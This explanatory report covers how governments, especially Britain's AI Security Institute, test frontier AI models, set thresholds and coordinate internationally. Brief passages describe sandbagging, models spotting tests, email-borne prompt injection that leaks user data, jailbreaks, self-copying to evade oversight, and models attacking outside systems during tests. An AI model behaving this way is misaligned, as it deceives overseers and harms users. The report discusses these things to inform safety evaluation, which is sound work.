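# How Governments Prepare for Next-Generation AI Models: Risk Management and International Coordination

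## What it means for a government to prepare for new AI models

A government prepares for new AI models by finding out, as early as it can, what the most capable ones can do. It then judges which of those abilities could cause serious harm and tries to have defences ready before the harm occurs. This work is new, and Britain founded its testing body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), only in 2023. *AI Safety Institutes*, a July 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy website, quotes the British body's mission at the time, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

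### Frontier models and the problem of surprise

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any model has reached at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can summarise a legal text, write software and operate a computer. A model can leave the frontier without changing if a better one comes out. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

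Developers create a model by having an algorithm adjust the billions or trillions of numbers that make up a neural network until the network does well at a measurable task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The model's other abilities are by-products of this process, not features that developers write in one by one. Some appear unexpectedly during training, and Bengio and colleagues describe these as hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. Researchers also cannot reliably identify a model's abilities by inspecting the finished network, because what it has learned is spread across so many numbers that they often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Further training, more computing time per answer, and software that lets the model use tools can all later raise performance well above what the developer first measured.

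So the developer learns what it has built largely by testing it. A government finds this out from the developer, its own tests, or the news.

If a government first learns about a new model on the day of its release, attackers get the model as soon as defenders do, and sometimes sooner. The think tank IFP reports that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, weeks after its release. Legislation can't fix this quickly, because major laws take years and the best systems improve from month to month. Some developers also publish *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall these models, and users can remove their protections more easily. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the performance of closed frontier models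 from four to seven months earlier on cyber tests, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. By that estimate, a government has about half a year before a new cyber ability that a company can still restrict becomes available in models that nobody can restrict.

A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may choose measures that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for good evidence may leave the public unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Testing models before release is an attempt to get the evidence sooner.

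### The vocabulary, with a cyberattack as the example

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a test in which AI models attacked a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine with a network connection but no login details for the network's accounts, and had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. Two models from the US company OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

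This was a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do. AISI switched off the models' protections because it wanted to measure only ability. The test did not measure whether a model tends to attack networks without being asked, or whether the version on sale would agree to help.

*Elicitation* is a tester's effort to get the model's best performance through tools, prompts, computing budget or further training. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all have improved the results (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

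*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. AISI did not measure this. To do so, researchers would give one group of people the model and another group only the usual tools, then compare how far each group got into the network. The result would depend heavily on who took part, since an expert intruder may gain only speed, while a beginner might go from no chance to a fair chance of getting in.

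A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask of it, or limiting who may use it. OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or another stated response. For example, a company might decide before training that it will offer a model only to vetted customers if the model can take over a well-defended network unaided. Deciding beforehand leaves the company less room to debate the response once it has an impressive and expensive model. Twelve companies published or updated documents with such commitments in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues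 note that these vary in the risks they cover, where they set the thresholds, and what happens when a model reaches one.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A dangerous ability behind strong safeguards may therefore carry less risk than a modest ability with none. Residual risk is rarely zero. Users can still sometimes get harmful help by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a request in the past tense. AISI's test did not measure the residual risk from the Astra models because AISI ran it without the safeguards.

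### Why a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent

GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's network. It does not follow that it never could.

When a model fails a test, the most common explanation is weak elicitation. The tester may have given the model too little time, the wrong tools or poorly written instructions, and a more patient attacker may do better. The model may also fail by chance. If it succeeds on average in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, it will still fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), and a tester who stops there will record a score of zero. An attacker who makes twenty attempts with the same model has roughly a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

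The model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging* and have observed in experiments. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Finally, a test covers only what its designers thought of. A model that fails to break into a network by one route may succeed by another, or may be good at something nobody tested, such as writing convincing messages to the network's staff.

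A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, because a model cannot repeatedly succeed by accident at something it is unable to do. But what a success shows depends on the test conditions. AISI's simulated network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today. A pass therefore shows that the model has the ability under the conditions of the test. A fail shows only that this tester did not find the ability with this much effort, so a government should not treat it as proof that the model is safe, and should at least repeat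 the test when tools and budgets improve.

### The steps of risk management

Risk management is the process that turns such findings into decisions. Standards use different terms, but their steps are much the same: identify the risks, analyse them, compare them with what is acceptable, treat them, monitor the result, and repeat.

For cyberattacks, identifying the risk means listing the steps an attacker would take, from choosing a target to stealing its data, and marking those where a model could help. Analysing the risk means finding out how capable the model is at those steps and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. AISI's test provides only part of this analysis, because the probability of an attack also depends on who wants to carry one out and how well the targets defend themselves.

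The comparison is the least settled step because someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. The developer is not an obvious choice when the harms fall on third parties, but in practice developers mostly make this decision. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for pre-release checks on a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Reducing the risk can mean changing the model, restricting access to it, releasing it in stages, or strengthening potential targets of attack. Monitoring then covers misuse, accidents and new ways of getting around the safeguards, any of which can require repeating the whole process.

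Four kinds of organisation share these steps, and what each can do differs a good deal.

| Step | Developer | Testing body | Regulator | Security agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Maps how people could misuse its model | Looks for new abilities across companies | Can say which risks a developer must consider | Knows how real attackers work |
| Analyse | Tests the model during development | Tests it independently, where it has access | Can demand information | Helps make tests realistic |
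| Compare | Decides whether to release | Gives advice | Can set binding limits | Advises on the threat |
| Treat | Adds safeguards, limits access | Looks for holes in the safeguards | Can penalise a breach of the rules | Tells organisations how to defend themselves |
| Monitor | Watches how customers use the model | Tests again as methods improve | Collects incident reports | Tracks real attacks |

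The last column is easy to overlook. After AISI's result, the NCSC told organisations to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. The NCSC could give this advice without OpenAI's consent or a new law. But the advice reached the public late. GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale two weeks before AISI published its result, although AISI had tested a pre-release version.

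### Bodies that advise and bodies that can compel

Most *national AI safety bodies*, the state bodies that test advanced models, have no power to regulate. AISI is a directorate of a British government department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on companies' goodwill. AISI's American counterpart, called CAISI here, its name until autumn 2026, also works mainly through agreements with developers.

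The European Union's AI Office does some of the same technical work, but it is also a regulator under the EU's AI Act. It can request information from developers and impose sanctions.

If a developer refuses a request, a regulator can insist, at least within its jurisdiction, while an advisory tester can only ask again. Nor can an advisory tester hold up a release if it finds something alarming. It can tell the developer, who may fix the problem, or tell ministers and security agencies, who have other ways to act. Advisory testing is more useful than these limits suggest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. But the arrangement works only as long as the companies, and the governments over them, want it to.

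The differences between the two types of body also make it harder for countries to share data. *AI Safety Institutes* lists differences in legal mandate among the obstacles, along with commercial secrecy, national security and unequal technical skill. A developer that gives confidential results to a friendly tester in one country has reason to wonder whether they will reach a regulator in another.

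### The like-minded countries

Governments often say they will coordinate this work with "like-minded" countries, meaning those whose values and interests they consider close enough to their own to trust on a given issue. The group therefore changes from issue to issue.

Official texts use the term "like-minded" loosely. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes a meeting that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, held on 18 September as one of "like-minded ministers". In Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Solomon spoke of convening G20 ministers that same day, apparently for the same meeting, and the G20 includes China and Russia. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers instead to "shared democratic values". In practice, the core like-minded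 countries are US allies in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region, many of which meet in the group of national testing bodies founded in November 2024 (here, the Network). CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* counted nine countries and the EU at the Network's first meeting.

Such partners can share mostly knowledge: test methods, findings about risks, staff, and work on common standards. The UK–Canada agreement covers all of these. They can less easily share the models themselves, because most belong to companies in one country. US developers produced almost two-thirds of the AI models that the research organisation Epoch classed as notable in 2024, and Chinese developers about a quarter. That count includes more than frontier models, but it shows the proportions. Britain has done as much testing as anyone but has no major AI developer. In October 2026 its AI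 minister, Kanishka Narayan, described being "reliant on someone else's technology", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. His comment followed reports that the White House had asked two US companies to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them.

Most countries that want binding international rules could not apply them to the leading developers. In September 2026, about 20 countries and the EU called for control of frontier models, including mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents (CNA, *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*). Neither the United States nor China signed (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The US president told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected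 any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Even allies share information unequally. Britain and Canada intend to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Norway, Japan and Singapore are not members, so what they learn about a dangerous capability will depend on what members choose to tell them.

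## 2023: Governments take on the testing of frontier models

At the start of 2023, only AI companies and a few outsiders they invited tested frontier models before release. By November, ten countries and the EU had agreed that governments should take part. Two papers from that year give the reasoning most fully. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) explained how tests could give early warning of dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) argued that self-regulation would not be enough. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that would be supervised, helped write both papers.

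### The argument for early warning

Anderljung and colleagues start from three premises: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly.

The evidence for sudden abilities came from language models that, past a certain size, began to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi. A model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but these skills seemed to jump. Some researchers called the jumps a mirage, arguing that the tests made steady progress look sudden by giving credit only for fully correct answers. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 60 per cent of the time will complete the whole task 0.6 per cent of the time. If its accuracy per step rises by half, to 90 per cent, it will complete the task 35 per cent of the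 time, nearly sixty times as often.

Anderljung and colleagues reply that success at the whole task is often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would predict it. That reply is good enough for governments, because officials want to know when a model will be able to complete an attack, and they cannot work out that date just from learning that the underlying skill grew steadily. Researchers also discovered abilities after models were released. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step improved its results considerably.

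As examples of misuse, the paper describes users who talk models out of their restrictions, and attackers who hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the user's private data. Developers also can't always tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the same copywriting can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. In 2023 it was unclear whether better training would solve these problems, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues were still reporting ways around the safeguards.

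The evidence on spread is more mixed. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The paper's other examples are weaker evidence. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had built a better model, but DeepMind was one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600, but they started from LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train. These cases show that copying a model is cheap, but not that a criminal group could build one from scratch, which cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 and costs far more now. Copying has mattered more as open-weight models have improved. Anderljung and colleagues thought that competitors usually matched a new result within one to two years, a much longer lag than AISI later found for cyber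 abilities in open-weight models.

If the premises hold, governments and developers have to find a dangerous ability before release, because nobody can withdraw a model that has already spread. Shevlane and colleagues set out what this would involve:

1. Before training a large model, the developer tests its predecessors and small experimental versions, and forecasts what the large one will do.
2. It tests the large model at intervals during training.
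3. It tests again before its own staff use the model for sensitive work, and again before release, with outside researchers and auditors taking part.
4. After release it watches how people use the model and designs new tests around what they discover.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes testing both what a model can do and what it tends to do. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, help with weapons and the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its rule of thumb is that developers should assume the worst about intentions and treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for such harm in the wrong hands. Bad results would be a reason to pause training, change the method, train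 a weaker model or restrict the release.

If abilities do appear suddenly at large scale, tests on small models will give little warning of them, as Shevlane and colleagues admit. The less predictable these abilities are, the more the plan depends on testing the large model itself, when the developer has already spent most of the money.

Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities this severe, so governments were acting on a prediction. They now have evidence for cyberattack abilities, because AISI has watched models take over a simulated company network.

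### Training compute as a first filter

Close testing of every model would waste effort, so governments needed a way to pick out the few that deserved it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For large language models a standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition). The training algorithm then needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

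6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

In the EU, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties to test them and manage their risks. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set the US threshold at 10²⁶. Training Llama 3.1 took almost four times the EU threshold and well under half the US one. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

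Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers plan how much they will use before training begins. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the main reason laws use compute is that it lets regulators identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly. Compute is also expensive. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost around $100 million or more, so a threshold at that level would not affect universities and small firms.

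Training compute is a poor measure of capability, mainly because training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁶, and the new model would fall below a fixed American threshold. Better data has the same effect. Someone could also further train an open model that was just below a threshold, and neither threshold counts the compute a model uses while answering. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as methods improve.

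*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", less direct than capability tests, which are also imperfect. It recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats compute as an initial filter. With such a filter, flagging a harmless model leads only to an unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, because that model may then receive no scrutiny at all.

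The US threshold lasted less than fifteen months. Under Biden's order, companies training models above it had to report their plans, security measures and test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His June 2026 order selects models by their cyber capabilities, using a classified threshold. The EU set its threshold in a law, the AI Act, which is harder to undo than an executive order.

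### From a taskforce to an institute

The UK government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, gave it an initial £100 million and modelled it on the team that had bought the country's Covid vaccines, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. The original aim was partly commercial, since ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain adopt AI as well as study AI safety. On 7 September, ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work on evaluating risk, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

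In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), Hogarth wrote that he had found only one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later, his researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in the field. By 30 October, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years and counted 11 partner organisations. Adding up years of experience makes the growth look impressive without showing how many people joined, but the team had clearly grown fast.

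The advisory board brought AI researchers together with security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Two of its members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Their membership shows how the paper's ideas came into government, though it doesn't prove that the paper changed ministers' minds. The Taskforce also hired outside expertise from partners including ARC Evals, which had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to replicate themselves, and Trail of Bits, which specialised in cybersecurity. Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop such tests, since otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". To develop them, the Taskforce depended on a promise of "deep model access" from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

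On 2 November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes its job as testing new frontier models, including open-source ones, before and after release. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists two further functions, safety research and the exchange of information between national and international bodies. The institute first aimed to have a testing process ready for the models that companies would release in 2024. It began with two foreign partners, the newly announced US AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore.

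### Five scenarios for 2030

A week before the institute's launch, the British government's science office published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which drew on more than 50 experts. Experts' estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in saying so. The paper describes five versions of 2030 rather than a single forecast. They differ in what AI can do, who controls it, how well safety measures work, how the public reacts and how countries get along.

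In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers openly release very capable models that behave in unexpected ways, and accidents and misuse cause serious harm. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies use narrower systems to automate jobs and face a public backlash. In "AI Wild West", many groups, including criminals and authoritarian states, have moderately capable systems. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and many businesses struggle to find much use for AI.

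The officials wanted ministers to look for policies that would work in all five scenarios. Testing before release, however, helps most when a few cooperative companies own the most capable systems, and it would achieve little in the "Wild West" scenario.

AI has advanced a long way since the paper, which described the autonomous agents of 2023 as frequently getting stuck in a loop. AISI's 2026 cyber results make the "AI Disappoints" scenario hard to believe, at least as an account of what AI can do. The paper found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, but reported that many experts thought this highly unlikely.

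### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit produced two texts, which accounts of it often treat as one.

| | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Statement on testing, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the UK, the US and the EU | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU |
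| Companies | None | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI |
| Main subject | Shared understanding of the risks | Testing of next-generation models, with a role for governments |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, states that frontier models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their abilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. The participating countries resolved to study the risks together and develop national policies suited to their circumstances, but none committed to any testing. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. The countries at the summit also backed a scientific assessment led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

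China's vice minister of science and technology signed the declaration, but Rappler reported that China was absent on the second day and did not join the agreement on testing. A smaller group of Britain's allies and partners joined it. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognised that governments had a growing role in seeing that someone other than the developer tested frontier models, before and after deployment. They would invest in public testing, work towards common methods and share results.

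None of this was binding. The text is the summit chair's statement of what participants had recognised. Governments "plan" to invest, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The statement sets no deadline for companies to hand over models, no minimum testing time and no penalty for refusing. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the agreement historic, while Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

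The wording also gave each government a role in testing models developed in its own country. Most frontier developers were American, so the United States had the central role. Other countries kept the right to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but they could only hope that the country of origin would share its test results.

### The objections, and the replies to them

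PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, called the agreement "a step in the right direction" but said that relying only on tests before deployment was dangerous, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Most of its reasons had already appeared in the two papers.

PauseAI's most concrete example was the leak of LLaMA. If a model can leak, a careful decision about releasing it may make no difference. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that thieves could steal a model even before deployment, and wanted developers to secure it accordingly. Shevlane and colleagues proposed isolating risky models from networks and requiring two people to authorise any change to the systems that run them. Developers can use testing to identify the models that most need this protection, but securing them takes separate measures.

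PauseAI also doubted that anyone knew how to test for self-replication safely, or for deception at all. Shevlane and colleagues largely conceded the point. They called evaluation "necessary but *not sufficient*" and warned that a good result could give developers false confidence. However, ARC Evals had begun testing GPT-4 and Claude for self-replication. Shevlane and colleagues proposed combining tests with slow, staged releases and research into how models work internally. That work and these proposals answer the charge that testing is useless, but they leave open how much confidence a clean result justifies.

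A model might also do damage before its release, for instance by copying itself out of the laboratory. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests during training and before internal use to catch this. The governments at Bletchley adopted only part of that plan. Their statement covers tests before and after deployment but sets no point during training for outside scrutiny. The danger became real in 2026, when models attacked outside systems during their developers' own tests.

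Users can give a model new abilities after testing by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed repeating a light version of the risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and keeping the ability to withdraw the model quickly. The governments' promise to test after deployment follows the same idea. This approach works for models that a company runs on its own computers. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it, so retesting can only help defenders know what to expect.

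PauseAI's remaining point was that people outside the agreement could still build dangerous AI. Anderljung and colleagues assumed that the enormous cost of frontier models would keep the number of builders small. They acknowledged this, and said that if millions of people could build such models, governments would do better to regulate how the models were used and strengthen society's defences.

Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, praised the testing commitments but told the summit that the world risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", as reported in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Anderljung and colleagues had recommended clear exemptions for small developers and powers for governments to act against abuses of market dominance, but the statement on testing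 included neither.

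## 2024: The first government tests and the founding of an international network

Governments published the first results of their own tests on frontier models in 2024. In May, Britain reported on five models already in public use. In November and December, Britain and the United States reported on two models they had tested before release. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the testing methods and the agreements that gave testers access have lasted longer.

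### Five models under colour names

AISI ran the first of these tests in April 2024, when its technical team had just passed 30 researchers, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* refers to the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know whether the institute had tested the companies' latest versions. Each developer got the detailed findings on its own model, but customers could not use the results to compare products.

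AISI tested the models' cyber abilities with *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model has to solve a security problem to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag". It used 83 public challenges for high school students and 12 for university students. The models could run code and edit files, and had three attempts at each challenge. The best models solved more than half of the high school challenges. On the university ones, they sometimes worked out what a compiled program did, but made no progress on the other types of problem. AISI also had experts write ten new challenges, because a model might have memorised solutions to the public ones during training. The models did about as well on the new challenges, so memorising probably explains little of their success.

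In chemistry and biology, AISI asked the models over 600 questions that experts had written for the tests. The models had to write out their answers, so they could not find them by eliminating wrong options. People with PhDs or relevant work experience answered the same questions, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most of the models did about as well as these experts. However, the comparison involved few people, with only two experts answering each basic biology question. Another AI model marked the answers. It rarely accepted a wrong one but often disagreed with human markers about partial credit.

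AISI tested autonomy with software tasks, sorted by how long an expert engineer would need. The Purple and Blue models completed between 20 and 40 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than an hour, but none of the long ones, which can take up to 20 hours. They tended to start with a good plan and then fail to test their work or correct an early mistake.

The worst results concerned safeguards, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* led with them. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. AISI developed one simple jailbreak for each of four models using a small set of questions, then tested it on other questions. With five attempts per question, every model answered almost every harmful question at least once. The Green model answered up to 28 per cent of AISI's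 own harmful questions without a jailbreak. AISI also found that the jailbreaks didn't substantially reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so someone who got past the safeguards could expect answers about as good as usual.

UK AISI warned that its tests did not establish whether a model was "safe" or "unsafe". The knowledge questions in particular could not show uplift, because an expert-level answer may be of little use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. AISI was starting randomised trials to measure uplift.

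Abilities have since grown much faster than safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing from November 2023. By the end of that period, models were far ahead of PhD-level experts on the biology questions, although UK AISI put the experts' average score at only 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Safeguards also improved, but UK AISI could still get past those of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In cyber, the leading models progressed from high school exercises to taking over a simulated company network in about two and a half years.

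### What companies and ministers promised in Seoul

AISI published its results just before the second AI summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments were beginning to get test scores but had not decided what score would be too high. In Seoul, companies and ministers signed separate texts on that question.

Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to assess its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If no measure could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or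 deploy the model. The companies were to publish their plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

On paper, this promise went further than the Bletchley statement on testing, which set no condition for stopping. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached one. It would consult its home government only "as appropriate" and could withhold commercially sensitive details. The promise led companies to write down their plans, but those plans set different thresholds.

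Twenty-seven countries and the EU supported the *Seoul Ministerial Statement*, but China did not. The ministers agreed to work towards common thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. As examples of abilities that could pose such risks, they named giving meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by the model copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

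The Paris summit ended without any agreed thresholds. One difficulty was already visible in AISI's results. AISI had measured knowledge, but the ministers' first example concerns uplift. Most of the five models matched PhD-level experts on AISI's questions, but nobody could tell from this whether they had crossed the threshold in the ministers' example or were far below it.

The two thresholds that now have official force measure different things: training compute in the EU and cyber capabilities in the United States. The American threshold is classified, so other governments cannot openly adopt it.

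### The agreements behind the tests

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, share information and consider exchanging staff. The memorandum gave neither institute access to an unreleased model. The institutes could share information only as national laws and "contracts" allowed, so a company could let one institute test a model on terms that kept the results from the other.

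AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June, and shared its results under the partnership with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the test as better than nothing but inferred that AISI's access had been shallow. Anthropic had said that its techniques for getting answers from a model that would otherwise refuse were internal, which suggested that AISI did not have them. Without them, a tester may see only refusals and learn little about what the model can do. The inference is plausible, but Anthropic did not say whether AISI had the techniques.

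CAISI obtained its own access to models on 29 August, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with it. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced access to "major new models" before and after their release. CAISI would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and would suggest safety improvements, working closely with AISI.

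*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) explains that these memoranda are not legally binding. NIST's announcement does not define a major model or mention a minimum testing time or any power to delay a release. Each company would decide what to do about any finding. The agreements covered only two developers, although Google, Meta and xAI had also supported government testing at Bletchley.

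### Two models tested before release

CAISI and AISI first used this access together to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published them four weeks later. They then tested OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and again gave the company their findings in time for it to act on them. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and CAISI and AISI published their findings on 18 December.

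The institutes ran separate tests and compared notes. For most tasks they set the model up as an *agent*, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a loop of three steps:

1. The testers' software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done so far.
2. The model reasons about the situation and proposes a command.
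3. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual machine, adds the output to the record and starts again.

The loop stops when the model succeeds or reaches a set limit, which was 100 messages in the American cyber tests. Before the full run, staff tried the set-up on practice tasks and fixed any problems that were hurting the model's performance.

For cyber tasks, the institutes reported *Pass@10*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure is suitable because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. On the American challenges, Sonnet's Pass@10 was 32.5 per cent, compared with 26.5 per cent for an average single attempt.

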